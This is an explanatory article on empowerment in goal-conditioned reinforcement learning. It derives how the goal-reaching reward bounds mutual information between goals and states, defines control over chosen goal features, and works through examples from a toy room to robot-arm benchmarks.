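# Empowerment relative to the goal space in agents trained on many goals

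## What is empowerment, and why does training on many goals reward it?

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choices can determine what happens next. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication, and its unit is the bit. An agent that can bring about either of two outcomes at will has one bit of empowerment, one that can pick among four has two bits, and one whose actions make no difference has zero. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the idea in 2005, in *Empowerment*, as a measure for any animal or machine that has sensors and can act. They wanted one quantity that underlies the particular things organisms seek (sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee, money for a person), and they chose how many options the organism has.

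Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one agent to reach many different goals, and the agent is given one of them at the start of each attempt. Empowerment is defined without goals, but it measures an agent's ability to make the future come out differently on demand, and an agent needs that ability to reach whatever goal it receives. Under some assumptions, the usual goal-reaching reward is a lower bound on an empowerment-like quantity, up to scale and a constant.

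### States, actions, policies and goals

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. When the agent takes an action a while the world is in state s, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on s and a. For a robot arm at a table, the state includes the angles of its joints and the position and speed of everything on the table, and an action is a set of motor commands. The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to what happens, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

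In the goal-conditioned version, the policy takes the goal g as a second input and becomes π(a|s,g). Before each attempt, the training procedure draws a goal from a distribution p(g), then rewards the agent for getting close to it. Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as the average of −d(s,g) over the goals and the states the policy visits, where d is a distance such as straight-line distance. The designer chooses both p(g) and d. In practice, goals often specify only part of the state, such as the position of a block on a table, so the reward covers control over only that part. The derivation below takes the simplest case, in which a goal is a complete state.

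### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy, written H, is the average uncertainty about something. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it equals −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after someone learns Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

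I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

It gives the number of bits that Y tells about X, and it comes out the same with X and Y swapped.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a small grid. An agent in the central cell steps up, down, left or right, each with probability one quarter. Its next cell has four equally likely values, so the entropy of the next cell is 2 bits. The move determines the next cell, so the conditional entropy is zero and the mutual information between move and cell is 2 bits. Now suppose a gale blows the agent into a random neighbouring cell whatever it does. The entropy of the next cell is still 2 bits, but knowing the move no longer helps to predict it, so the mutual information, which counts only the variation the agent causes, drops to zero.

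In a corner of the same grid, without the gale, two of the four moves run into a wall and leave the agent where it is. If it still picks each move a quarter of the time, it stays put half the time and reaches each of its two neighbouring cells a quarter of the time, which gives 1.5 bits. It can do slightly better by splitting one third of the probability between the two wall moves, since they have the same result, and giving one third to each of the other moves. The three outcomes are then equally likely, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, the most that any way of choosing moves can achieve.

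This maximum is the channel capacity, which Claude Shannon devised to measure the most information a sender can get through a communication line to a receiver. Here the action is the message and the next state is the received signal. Capacity depends only on the line, while mutual information also depends on how the sender uses it.

### From action sequences to skills

Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's next n actions to its sensor reading n steps later:

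empowerment = max over p(a₁,…,aₙ) of I(A₁,…,Aₙ ; S after n steps)

The S in their formula is deliberately a sensor reading. If a neurosurgeon sees that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but the patient never perceives the result, that ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. The number of readings a sensor can tell apart therefore limits empowerment. In one of their simulations, an agent lives on a grid around a signal source, and an evolutionary search designs its sensor, with at most twenty sampling points, to maximise empowerment over four steps. Next to the source, the best sensors reach 4.322 bits, which is log₂ 20, the most that twenty readings can carry. At the farthest position tested, the best sensor reaches 2.807 bits, equivalent to seven outcomes the agent can choose between without error.

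The distribution that attains the maximum in the definition is used to measure how many outcomes a state offers, not to predict how an agent will behave. In the corner of the grid, it puts a third of its probability on walking into walls. Salge, Glackin and Polani, in *Empowerment – An Introduction* (2013), explicitly distinguish it from the distribution that governs an agent driven by empowerment. Such an agent uses the score to compare places, and would leave the corner for the middle.

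The 2005 definition also has the agent commit to its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) calls such agents open-loop, and credits a 2011 thesis by Philippe Capdepuy with extending the definition to closed-loop agents, which observe the world between actions. The difference matters when the world is noisy. Someone who crosses a windy square with eyes shut, following a list of steps, could end up almost anywhere, but they would reach the far door if they watched it and corrected for each gust.

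Skill learning builds this in by replacing the list of actions with a code z. The agent receives z at the start and keeps it while its policy π(a|s,z) reacts to each state. A skill is the policy's behaviour for one value of z. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023), which credits the closed-loop version to Karol Gregor and colleagues, also treats this as a channel. The input is the code, the output is the state after n actions, and the policy and the world together determine how reliably the code produces that state. The mutual information I(Z; Sₙ | s₀) measures how many distinct skills the agent has from its starting state s₀. Three bits correspond to eight skills whose final states never overlap.

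A goal is also a code that the policy receives at the start and keeps. A goal-conditioned policy is therefore a skill-conditioned policy whose codes have meanings the designer chose in advance, so the mathematics of skills applies to it too.

### The hiker on the peak

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two senses of how much control an agent has, being in control and exerting control, with the example of a mountain hiker. A hiker on the peak is in control because they could take any of many trails down. They exert control by walking down whichever trail they choose.

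Effective empowerment belongs to the second. It is the mutual information I(Z; S₊ | s₀) that a particular set of skills achieves from a particular start, with every code equally likely. S₊ stands for the state at a random later moment, and the discount factor sets how far ahead that moment tends to fall. No maximum appears in this definition, so a clumsy set of skills scores low even in a place full of possibilities. Potential empowerment belongs to the first hiker, and equals the highest effective empowerment that any set of skills could achieve from s₀. It is a property of the place. (Fixing the codes as equally likely loses nothing, because a policy can always assign several codes to the same behaviour.)

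An agent rewarded at every step for the potential empowerment of its current state climbs to the peak and stays there, while an agent that maximises effective empowerment from the peak learns many distinct ways down. According to Ji and colleagues, widely used skill-learning methods maximise effective empowerment, though some of the papers behind them just call it empowerment, and nobody has yet found a way to maximise potential empowerment at scale in large continuous worlds. Belikov notes that empowerment in the 2005 sense belongs to a state, the world's dynamics and the available actions, so a policy can't literally increase it, and can only come closer to the maximum or move to a state with a higher one.

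### Deriving the goal-reaching reward

Choi and colleagues start from the mutual information between the goal and the states the agent visits in pursuit of it:

I(S;G) = H(G) − H(G|S)

A guessing game helps in reading it. An observer knows how the training procedure draws goals but has not heard which goal the agent received. H(G) is the observer's uncertainty before seeing anything. The observer then sees a state that the agent reached, and H(G|S) is the uncertainty left. If the agent's whereabouts give its goal away, the second term is small and the mutual information is large. Written as an average over goals and visited states, the same quantity is

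I(S;G) = E[ log p(g|s) ] + H(G)

where p(g|s) is the probability that an ideal observer, on seeing state s, would give to goal g.

This ideal probability is out of reach in most problems. Computing it would mean running the policy and the world backwards through every path that could have led to s. The standard remedy is to put some other guessing rule q(g|s) in its place, which researchers call a decoder or a discriminator. A wrong decoder can only make the guesses worse on average. The loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions that is never negative. Hence

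I(S;G) ≥ E[ log q(g|s) ] + H(G)

for every choice of q. This is the variational lower bound. Most skill-learning methods train q alongside the policy, so that the bound tightens as training goes on. Choi and colleagues ask what happens if nobody trains q at all, and fix it as a Gaussian bell curve centred on the state, with a constant spread σ. Such a decoder guesses that the goal was probably near the place where the agent is. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a squared distance plus a constant:

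log q(g|s) = −‖g − s‖² / (2σ²) − (d/2) log(2πσ²)

with d the number of dimensions. Substituting this into the bound gives

I(S;G) ≥ −(1/(2σ²)) E‖g − s‖² + H(G) − (d/2) log(2πσ²)

The designer has fixed the goal distribution and σ, so the policy can't affect the last two terms. Training can improve only the first term, the average negative squared distance to the goal, which is the standard goal-conditioned reward. (The paper's main text omits the factor of ½ that its appendix keeps, but this doesn't change which policy is best.) Training an agent to minimise squared distance to random goals therefore also raises a lower bound on the information that the agent's behaviour carries about its goal.

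### What training changes and what the goals fix

In the formula I(S;G) = H(G) − H(G|S), the designer sets H(G) by choosing the goals, and training lowers H(G|S) as the agent learns to end up in recognisably different places for different goals. Training doesn't change H(G), which is the most that I(S;G) can be. An agent with two equally likely goals can therefore never score more than one bit, however skilful it becomes and whatever else it could do in its world.

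Adding goals raises the cap on the mutual information, but it does not always raise the mutual information itself. Suppose an agent has eight equally likely goals, four of them in rooms behind one locked door. It always reaches the four open goals, and it ends up at the door when given any of the others. H(G) is 3 bits. Half the time, the observer finds the agent at the door and cannot tell which of the four locked goals it was given, so H(G|S) is 1 bit and the mutual information is 2 bits. If the designer removes three of the locked goals and makes the remaining five equally likely, the mutual information rises to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, even though the agent can do no more than before.

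*Hierarchical Empowerment* uses the same trade-off to question hand-made goal sets. If the set is much smaller than the region the agent can reach, the agent learns fewer skills than it could, and if the set is much larger, many of the skills are redundant. Either way, the best goal-reaching score falls well short of the empowerment available. The paper's method therefore also learns the goal distribution, with a reward for large sets of goals that the agent can reach. A review of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), cites a similar argument by Silviu Pitis and colleagues that maximising empowerment is roughly the same as maximising the size of the set of goals the agent can achieve.

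### How loose the bound is

Choi and colleagues describe the goal-reaching bound as generally very loose, because the decoder doesn't adapt. To see how loose, suppose training draws goals uniformly along an eight-metre corridor and the fixed decoder assumes a spread of one metre. The results for four agents, in bits, are as follows.

| What the agent does | True I(S;G) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
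| Stops at a random spot, whatever the goal | 0 | −6.0 |
| Always walks to the middle | 0 | −2.2 |
| Walks to the goal, with errors of about 10 cm | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Walks to the goal's mirror image, with errors of about 10 cm | 4.3 | −13.7 |

The accurate agent conveys about 4.3 bits, but the bound is only 1.7 bits because the decoder's σ is one metre, while the agent's errors are ten centimetres. Setting σ to ten centimetres raises the bound to almost exactly 4.3 bits. One way to find that value is to have the decoder learn σ.

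Because the bound is loose, the reward can also improve while control stays the same. An agent that stops wandering and always stands in the middle of the corridor gains almost four bits on the bound, but its behaviour still reveals nothing about its goal. Early progress in goal-reaching may partly be improvement of this kind. The agent that walks to the mirror image of its goal has as much control as the accurate agent, since an observer who knew its habit could infer every goal from its behaviour, yet it earns the worst reward in the table. Mutual information doesn't depend on which behaviour goes with which code, but a high goal-reaching reward requires one particular pairing. This makes the reward stricter than empowerment, but also much more useful to whoever is giving the instructions.

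The loose bound is worth accepting because the fixed decoder gives a reward that stays the same throughout training. When the decoder is learned alongside the policy, all the skills stay near the starting point at first, so the decoder can hardly reward one over another. The goal-reaching reward gives each goal its own target location from the start of training.

A more recent result does not need the Gaussian and gives guarantees in both directions. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) defines goal sensitivity as the average gain in return from giving the agent the goal it will be rewarded for reaching, compared with giving it a goal drawn at random. Suppose a world has N states, each equally likely to be the goal, and the agent earns 1 for being in the goal state at exactly step K. An agent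 given a random goal has a 1/N chance of being in the rewarded state at that step. The average return of an agent given the correct goal therefore equals goal sensitivity plus 1/N, so maximising one maximises the other.

They then show that the return sets lower and upper bounds on the mutual information between goal and final state. With sixteen states, this information is at most 4 bits. By their formulas, it must be between about 3.1 and 3.8 bits for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, and between about 1.0 and 3.0 bits for one that succeeds 50% of the time. At one success in sixteen, which is chance, both bounds are zero. High success on many goals therefore guarantees a good deal of control, while moderate success is compatible with a wide range of control.

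The theorem requires a finite number of states and actions, and each goal must be a full state. The upper end of the band also requires an agent that never does better at a goal when told to pursue a different one. If the agent earns its reward for reaching the goal at any time within a window, the equality becomes an inequality, and the policy with the greatest goal sensitivity is sometimes not the best policy.

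### No direct reward for climbing

All of this concerns effective empowerment. From a given starting state, the goal-reaching bound is at most I(S;G), which is at most the potential empowerment of that state. Training raises the goal-reaching bound but not the potential empowerment, which depends on the starting state and the environment.

For the hiker, practice on goals spread over the mountain teaches the routes to those goals. It doesn't reward going up to the peak and waiting there, unless the peak is itself the goal or lies on the way to one. Ji and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a grid world in which a key lies at the top of a hallway and certain areas are open only to an agent that carries it. The agent that follows potential empowerment picks up the key and then goes to the middle of the room, even though it has no task, because with the key it has the largest number of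 distinguishable skills there. A goal-conditioned agent in the same grid would have a reason to fetch the key if its goal lay in one of the closed areas, but otherwise the detour would only delay it.

Being well placed has some value for later tasks. Ji and colleagues prove that in small discrete worlds, the more empowerment a state has, the higher the guaranteed minimum on how well an agent starting there can adapt to a reward it has not seen before, provided the new reward favours no part of the world in advance. They also prove that the guarantee fails in continuous worlds and for rewards that concentrate on certain states. Ordinary goal-reaching training does not reward being well placed for later tasks, because the agent is reset after every attempt. Training could begin to reward a central position if new goals kept arriving without a reset and the reward from later goals counted towards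 earlier decisions, because where the agent finished one goal would then affect its chances at the next.

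## How much control is rewarded when goals name only some features?

When a robot arm's goals are positions for a block, the reward does not depend on the arm's joint angles, the other objects on the table or the light in the room. The goal map φ is the function that extracts the features that matter for the reward from a full state s. For this arm, φ(s) is the block's position. The goal space is the set of values φ can take, and training draws its goals from that set.

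The derivation for complete states still works with φ(s) in place of s. The reward becomes −‖g − φ(s)‖², and up to scale and a constant its average is a lower bound on I(G; φ(S)), the number of bits that the goal features carry about the goal. The most control over these features that an agent could have from a starting state s₀ is

E_φ(s₀) = max over policies of I(Z; φ(S₊) | s₀)

where Z is the skill code and S₊ is the later state. "Goal-space empowerment" is a convenient name for this quantity, though not a standard one. Full-state empowerment, E(s₀), is the same expression with S₊ in place of φ(S₊). Both are kinds of potential empowerment, so they describe what the agent could do from s₀ and not what a trained policy does.

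### Why goal-space empowerment has two ceilings

Goal-space empowerment can't exceed full-state empowerment. The proof takes a few lines. An observer who sees the full state can work out φ of it, so hearing φ as well tells them nothing new, and I(Z; S₊) = I(Z; S₊, φ(S₊)). The chain rule for mutual information splits what two sources tell about Z into what one tells and what the other adds:

I(Z; S₊) = I(Z; φ(S₊)) + I(Z; S₊ | φ(S₊))

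The last term is the number of bits the rest of the state adds about the code once the goal features are known. It is never negative, so I(Z; φ(S₊)) ≤ I(Z; S₊) for every policy. This is the data-processing inequality, by which processing a signal can't increase the information it carries about its source. For the policy that attains the maximum in E_φ, the left side equals E_φ and the right side is at most E, so E_φ ≤ E.

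The size of the goal space also limits goal-space empowerment, which is at most log₂ of the number of goal values, just as a sensor with twenty possible readings can carry at most log₂ 20 bits.

The chain rule also gives the price of adding a feature to the goals. If F is a new feature with m possible values, then

I(Z; φ(S₊), F) = I(Z; φ(S₊)) + I(Z; F | φ(S₊))

and the second term is at most log₂ m. A two-way switch can add at most 1 bit and an eight-way dial at most 3. Bits add up while goals multiply, so ten switches add at most 10 bits but make the goal space 1,024 times larger.

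A feature that never changes adds nothing to goal-space empowerment, because it has no entropy. A feature that changes by itself, like the weather, also adds nothing if it doesn't affect how the agent's choices turn out. Capdepuy's thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010, though others date it to 2011), gives an example with two bits. The agent picks one, the environment sets the other at random, and the outcome is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who sees only the outcome learns nothing about the agent's choice, but one who also sees the environment's bit can work the choice out exactly. Adding the environment's bit to the goals would therefore raise goal-space empowerment from zero to one bit, although the agent has no influence over that bit. An uncontrollable feature has this effect only when it scrambles the effects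 of the agent's actions and the agent can't see it in time to compensate.

### A room with a box and five lamps

Suppose a robot works in a room with nine floor cells, a box that can stand on any of four shelves, and five lamps. Its actions always have the intended result, and each attempt lasts long enough to produce any combination of robot position, box position and lamp settings. The room has 9 × 4 × 2⁵ = 1,152 states.

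In a deterministic world like this one, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, a result that Ji and colleagues restate from earlier work. The agent attains it by using one skill for each reachable state, all equally often. For the room, full-state empowerment is log₂ 1,152, or about 10.17 bits.

| Goals are about | Goal values | Goal-space empowerment (bits) | Full states per goal value |
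|---|---|---|---|
| Whether lamp 1 is on | 2 | 1 | 576 |
| The box's shelf | 4 | 2 | 288 |
| The robot's cell | 9 | 3.17 | 128 |
| All five lamps | 32 | 5 | 36 |
| The box and the robot's cell | 36 | 5.17 | 32 |
| The box and the lamps | 128 | 7 | 9 |
| Everything | 1,152 | 10.17 | 1 |

The robot can control the three kinds of feature independently, so their bits add up to 2 + 3.17 + 5 = 10.17. A goal map can also keep only part of the information about a feature. Instructions such as "light three lamps" specify only the number of lit lamps, which has six possible values and contributes log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, compared with 5 bits for goals that specify each lamp.

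Bits measure how many distinctions there are, whether or not anyone cares about them. The room's owner may want only the box moved, yet goals about the lamps reward more than twice as much control as goals about the box. When goals cover everything, about half the bits concern the lamps.

The robot's actions also limit its empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines empowerment over a whole trajectory, for an agent that observes the world as it acts, and bounds it by T log₂ |A| for T steps and |A| available actions. This total covers all T steps, so it can be compared directly with the entropy of the goals. If the robot has six actions, each step adds at most 2.58 bits. Controlling the whole room therefore takes at least four steps, and in practice it would take many more because the robot has to walk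 between the switches.

### Policies the reward can't tell apart

A reward that depends on the state only through φ has the form r(φ(s), g). Its expected total is

Σ_g p(g) Σ_t γᵗ Σ_x p(φ(S_t) = x | g) · r(x, g)

where γ is the discount factor. The policy appears in this expression only through the probability of each feature value x at each step t, given the goal g. Two policies that give the same probabilities earn exactly the same reward.

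Three robots trained on goals about the box can earn the same reward while treating the lamps differently. The first carries the box to the requested shelf and touches nothing else. The second moves the box in the same way and at the same speed but brushes against the switches, leaving the lamps in a random pattern. The third also moves the box this way, and uses the lamps to display the shelf number in binary.

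The same holds for skill learning when the objective is I(Z; φ(S₊)). Suppose a robot has 1,152 codes. One policy uses each code for a different arrangement of the whole room, so I(Z; S₊) is 10.17 bits, made up of 2 bits about the box and 8.17 bits in I(Z; S₊ | φ(S₊)). Another policy assigns 288 codes to each shelf and always leaves the lamps and the robot's final position the same. Its I(Z; S₊) is 2 bits, but both policies score 2 bits on the objective.

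The tie is exact only for rewards of this form. A penalty for energy use would favour the robot that moves least, and discounting favours whichever robot gets the box to its shelf soonest. The unmentioned parts of the room also matter when the robot has to change them to reach a goal, for example by unlocking a door to get to the box. When two policies do tie, the reward does not determine which one training will find.

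### Empowerment was always relative to a sensor

The sensor in the 2005 definition of empowerment already served the same purpose as φ. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv and also from 2005, shows how much the choice of sensor matters. An agent on an endless grid can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells at each step, and its sensor reports its position. It can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, or 61 in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits.

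They then put a box on the grid. If the agent can push the box but its sensor detects only the agent's own position, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere, because the box never gets in the way. If the sensor also detects the box's position, empowerment rises near the box to as much as 7.79 bits, equivalent to about 221 distinguishable combinations of agent and box position. The agent's abilities are the same in both cases. The extra 1.86 bits come from including the box's position in the sensor reading, and adding it to the goals would raise empowerment relative to the goal space in the same way.

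The gain is smaller than the room example might suggest, because five steps aren't enough to move both the agent and the box to any position. An immovable box blocks some paths, so empowerment falls slightly near it, to 5.86 bits at the lowest, but empowerment is the same whether or not the sensor reports the box. So a feature can affect how much control an agent has even when including it in the goals doesn't increase empowerment.

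*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) builds the choice of features into the formula. The state X is a list of numbers, and a matrix C, the sensor, selects the components that the agent tries to control. Empowerment is the channel capacity from the agent's actions to the sensed output, Y = CX. Because the components are continuous, a perfect sensor would make the capacity infinite, so the method adds noise to the sensor. Goals stated in real numbers have the same problem. They can take infinitely many values, so log₂ of the number of values gives no finite ceiling, and the number of bits depends on how finely the goals distinguish one value from another.

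With this kind of channel, naming fewer features in the goals can also increase control over the ones that remain. Suppose an agent's choices can spread its final position with a total variance of 1 m², divided as it likes between east–west and north–south, and the sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to each coordinate. The capacity for one coordinate is ½ log₂(1 + variance/noise variance). If goals name both coordinates, an equal split is best and gives 2.84 bits for each, or 5.67 in total. If goals name only the east–west coordinate, the agent can put all the variance there and get 3.33 bits. Dropping a coordinate therefore loses 2.34 bits overall but adds about half a bit of control over the remaining one. The room example has no such trade-off, because the robot has time for everything.

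### What the agent can see is a separate limit

A sensor in the 2005 sense is both what the agent perceives and what the formula scores. Goal-conditioned training separates the two. The policy can take in the full state, including the lamps, while the reward depends only on the box. Or an agent might have goals about the whole room but a poor view of it. Results about observation encoders, which compress what an agent sees before the policy uses it, mostly concern the loss from a poor view.

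Capdepuy has a theorem for each. He bounds the scoring side by splitting the path from action to sensor reading into a motor channel, from action to environment, and a sensor channel, from environment to reading. The capacity of the whole path is at most the smaller of the two capacities, by the same data-processing step that bounds goal-space empowerment. If φ replaces the sensor, the sensor channel's capacity is log₂ of the number of goal values and the motor channel's is full-state empowerment, so his theorem gives both ceilings. He also points out that the whole path's capacity can be lower than both, because the agent may change parts of the world that the sensor doesn't register. For example, an agent that can only see and can only make sounds has no empowerment.

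His other result is that an agent has more empowerment the more it knows about its current state when it chooses its actions. In one of his examples, three cells are in a line, and the agent can step left, step right or stay. If it starts at one end and knows which, it has 1 bit of empowerment. If it is equally likely to be at either end and can't tell which, it has 0.58 bits, because each action could lead to either of two cells.

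Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025), in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, tighten this bound. Some agents can't infer the full state from what they observe, so they compare encoders with a sufficient statistic, a summary of the observation that keeps everything needed to predict the next observation from the next action. They prove that no encoder gives higher average empowerment than one that outputs sufficient statistics, assuming that the current observation and action contain all the past information useful for predicting the next observation. As an example, they describe an agent in a square room whose encoder maps every position to the same code. The agent has to use the same skills from every corner, including skills that walk into a wall. Its skills for moving right and moving down can also end in many of the same places, which makes them hard to tell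 apart.

A goal map therefore limits which outcomes count, without limiting the agent's input as an encoder does. In the room with the lamps, suppose each switch toggles its lamp, the lamps start in a random pattern, and the encoder hides them from the policy. The robot can still flip any switch, but it can't know whether that turns the lamp on or off, so it has no control over the final pattern. Its full-state empowerment falls from 10.17 bits to 5.17, while its empowerment over the box stays at 2 bits. If instead the robot sees everything and the goals are about the box, goal-space empowerment is also 2 bits, but the robot keeps all its control over the lamps and gets no reward for it.

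Experiments by Levy and colleagues also show that uncontrollable features can lower estimated empowerment in practice. They trained agents in a two-dimensional room and in a copy of it whose observations included two extra random numbers. These numbers are unrelated to the agent's actions, so in theory they neither add nor remove empowerment. With a learned encoder, the information between skills and observations was about 11.5 bits in the plain room and 11.0 in the noisy one. Without an encoder, it dropped from 11.1 bits to 6.6. These figures are lower-bound estimates, and the method needs a model of how the world responds to actions, but the drop suggests that irrelevant features can make control much harder to learn.

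### Does full-state empowerment help with goals about a few features?

Salge, Glackin and Polani proposed that seeking empowerment leaves an agent better prepared for a wide range of future goals. If so, an agent with high full-state empowerment should also do well when someone later gives it goals about the box. Ji and colleagues give the most precise partial answer so far by proving a guarantee for rewards the agent has not seen before.

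The agent in their theorem has learned a set of skills from a starting state, and it picks whichever of them earns most under the new reward. The reward assigns each state an independent random number from a bell curve centred on zero, whose variance is the number of states. This distribution is isotropic, meaning that it varies equally in every direction and so favours no state or combination of states. If J is the average return of the best skill, then

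J ≥ I(Z; S₊ | s₀) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

The information here is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and the denominator comes to about 2.

The theorem's lower bound on average return can be very loose. For the room, 10.17 bits is 7.05 nats, so the bound is 3.5. The actual average return is about 111, because the robot can go straight to the best of 1,152 states. This fits the experiments of Ji and colleagues, in which the bound tightens as the agent gains firmer control over a fixed set of outcomes and loosens as the number of distinct skills grows.

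The theorem also doesn't rank starting states, as Ji and colleagues show with two small worlds. In the first, the agent has two skills, each of which reaches its own target with certainty, so the skills carry 1 bit. In the second, it has three skills, each of which hits its own target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two with probability 7/60. The skills' outcomes overlap, so they carry only about 0.57 bits. Yet with rewards scaled to each world's number of targets, the best skill earns about 0.80 on average in the first world and 0.95 in the second, because the extra target adds more reward than the lost precision takes away.

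The guarantee fails in continuous worlds because easily distinguished skills can lead to almost the same place. Ji and colleagues construct a world in which K skills lead to K separate points inside a ball of radius ε. The information is γ log K, which grows without limit as K grows. But under any reward that changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, such as negative distance to a goal, no two skills differ in return by more than 2γε. If a fingertip can stop at 1,024 distinguishable points in a ball of radius 1 mm, it has almost 10 bits of empowerment, but choosing among those points brings it at most 2 mm closer to any goal. A coarser goal map would remove most of this excess. If goals specify position only to the nearest centimetre, the ball overlaps at most eight goals, so goal-space empowerment is at most 3 bits.

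For goals about a few features, the most important result covers random rewards that vary more in some directions than in others. The guarantee then shrinks, because it is multiplied by √λ_min, where λ_min is the variance in the direction in which rewards vary least. Cutting that variance to a quarter halves the guarantee. Ji and colleagues also show that, for any number of skills, there is a world and a reward distribution in which the skills carry as much information as before but choosing among them gains nothing, because the reward varies only in ways that no skill affects.

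Goals about a few features are an extreme case of unevenness. A reward that depends on φ(s) is the same for all states that share a goal value. With goals about the box, the 288 states with the box on shelf 2 receive equal rewards. Rewards therefore vary in only four of the 1,152 independent directions, one for each shelf. The variance in the other 1,148 is zero, so λ_min is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The same happens with any goal map that merges even two states. Ji and colleagues do not discuss goal maps, but this application follows directly from their formula. Real goal rewards, such as 1 for the right shelf and 0 otherwise, are not drawn from a bell curve, but they also give merged states equal values.

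An agent with a guarantee of zero may still succeed, depending on where its empowerment comes from. Suppose each attempt is so short that the robot can only use what is within reach of its starting place. At the lamp panel it can set all five lamps, which gives it 5 bits of empowerment. At the shelves it can move the box to any of the four shelves, which gives it 2 bits. An agent that seeks full-state empowerment goes to the panel. If it then receives a random goal about the box, it succeeds only when the box is already on the right shelf, one time in four. From the shelves it would succeed every time.

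The chain rule shows when full-state empowerment is high enough to help. The part of it that comes from unmentioned features is at most log₂ k, where k is the largest number of full states that share a goal value. Therefore

E_φ(s₀) ≥ E(s₀) − log₂ k

For goals about the box, k is 288 and log₂ k is 8.17, so a starting state with 9 bits of full-state empowerment must offer at least 0.83 bits of control over the box. The lamp panel's 5 bits don't guarantee any control over the box, since the lamps can account for all of them. When goals name fewer features, k is larger and full-state empowerment guarantees less control over the features they name.

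The theorem of Ji and colleagues becomes useful again if it is applied to goal values instead of full states. Its proof uses only the probability that each skill gives to each member of a finite set of outcomes, which can be the values of φ. For rewards that vary evenly over the four shelves, 2 bits of control over the box guarantee an average return of about 0.69, and the actual value is 2.06. At the lamp panel both numbers are zero. Goal-space empowerment is therefore the better guide to how well a starting place will serve later goals, provided that someone has already chosen which features those goals will concern. The later goals must also be spread fairly evenly over the goal space. If nearly all of them concern two of the shelves, the guarantee weakens for the same reason as before.

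## What do agents learn to control when goals are hand-picked coordinates?

In most goal-reaching experiments with simulated robots, a researcher writes the goal map by hand, usually as a short list of coordinates. Policies trained this way still learn to control parts of the state that earn no reward, because a robot often has to move one thing to move another.

### Goals for robot arms and hands

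Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a simulated arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper on three tasks: pushing a box across a table, striking a puck so that it slides to a target out of the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The state holds the angles and speeds of the joints and the position, rotation and speed of the object. The goal is the object's target position, given as three coordinates, and the goal map reads the object's position from the state. At each step the reward is 0 if the object is within a set distance of the target and −1 otherwise. An attempt counted as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or within 20 cm for the puck. The agent learns very little from such sparse rewards at first, so the method also replays failed attempts as if the position the object reached had been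 the goal.

Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, turned these tasks into a public suite with a tolerance of 5 cm. They added a task of moving the gripper itself and several tasks for a human-like robot hand with 24 joints, 20 of them independently movable. The table gives the size of each observation and goal. The arm's observation counts come from *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and the count of 61 for the hand comes from *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025), which still uses goals of the same form.

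| Task | Numbers observed | Numbers in the goal | Success test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: move the gripper | 10 | 3 (gripper position) | Within 5 cm |
| Arm: push, slide or lift an object | 25 | 3 (object position) | Within 5 cm |
| Hand: place the fingertips | 63 | 15 (five fingertip positions) | Average error under 1 cm |
| Hand: move and turn a block | 61 | 7 (position and rotation) | Within 1 cm and 0.1 radians |
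| Hand: move and turn a pen | 61 | 7 (position and rotation) | Within 5 cm and 0.1 radians, ignoring roll about the pen's length |

The pushing goal covers three of the 25 numbers in the observation, and one of them, the height, is the same for every target because the targets lie on the table. The goal leaves out the box's rotation, so the box may arrive facing any way. The learned policy uses this freedom, and Plappert and colleagues describe its behavior as usually a mixture of pushing and rolling.

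The goal can also contain more numbers than the reward depends on. In some versions of the block task, the success test checks only rotation, although the goal still has seven numbers. In the pen task, the test ignores rotation about the pen's long axis.

### How much control a perfect score requires

The tolerance and the spread of the targets determine how much control a perfect policy must have. Andrychowicz and colleagues drew pushing targets uniformly from a square of 30 by 30 cm. Suppose the box always ends within 7 cm of its target. An observer who sees where it ended knows that the target lies in a circle of 154 cm², out of a square of 900 cm². The box's final position therefore carries at least log₂(900/154), or about 2.5 bits, about the goal. (This leaves out their rule of discarding targets that the box already meets.)

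The same calculation gives about 1.5 bits for the puck, whose targets are spread over a larger area but have a 20 cm tolerance, and about 4.5 bits for lifting, where the height varies too. Tightening the pushing tolerance to 5 cm raises the requirement for pushing from 2.5 bits to 3.5. In one of the block tasks, the agent only has to turn the block about a single axis to within 0.1 radians of the target. A full circle is about 6.28 radians and the tolerance leaves a window of 0.2, so perfect success requires about 5 bits, which is more than lifting requires even though the goal has one varying number instead of three.

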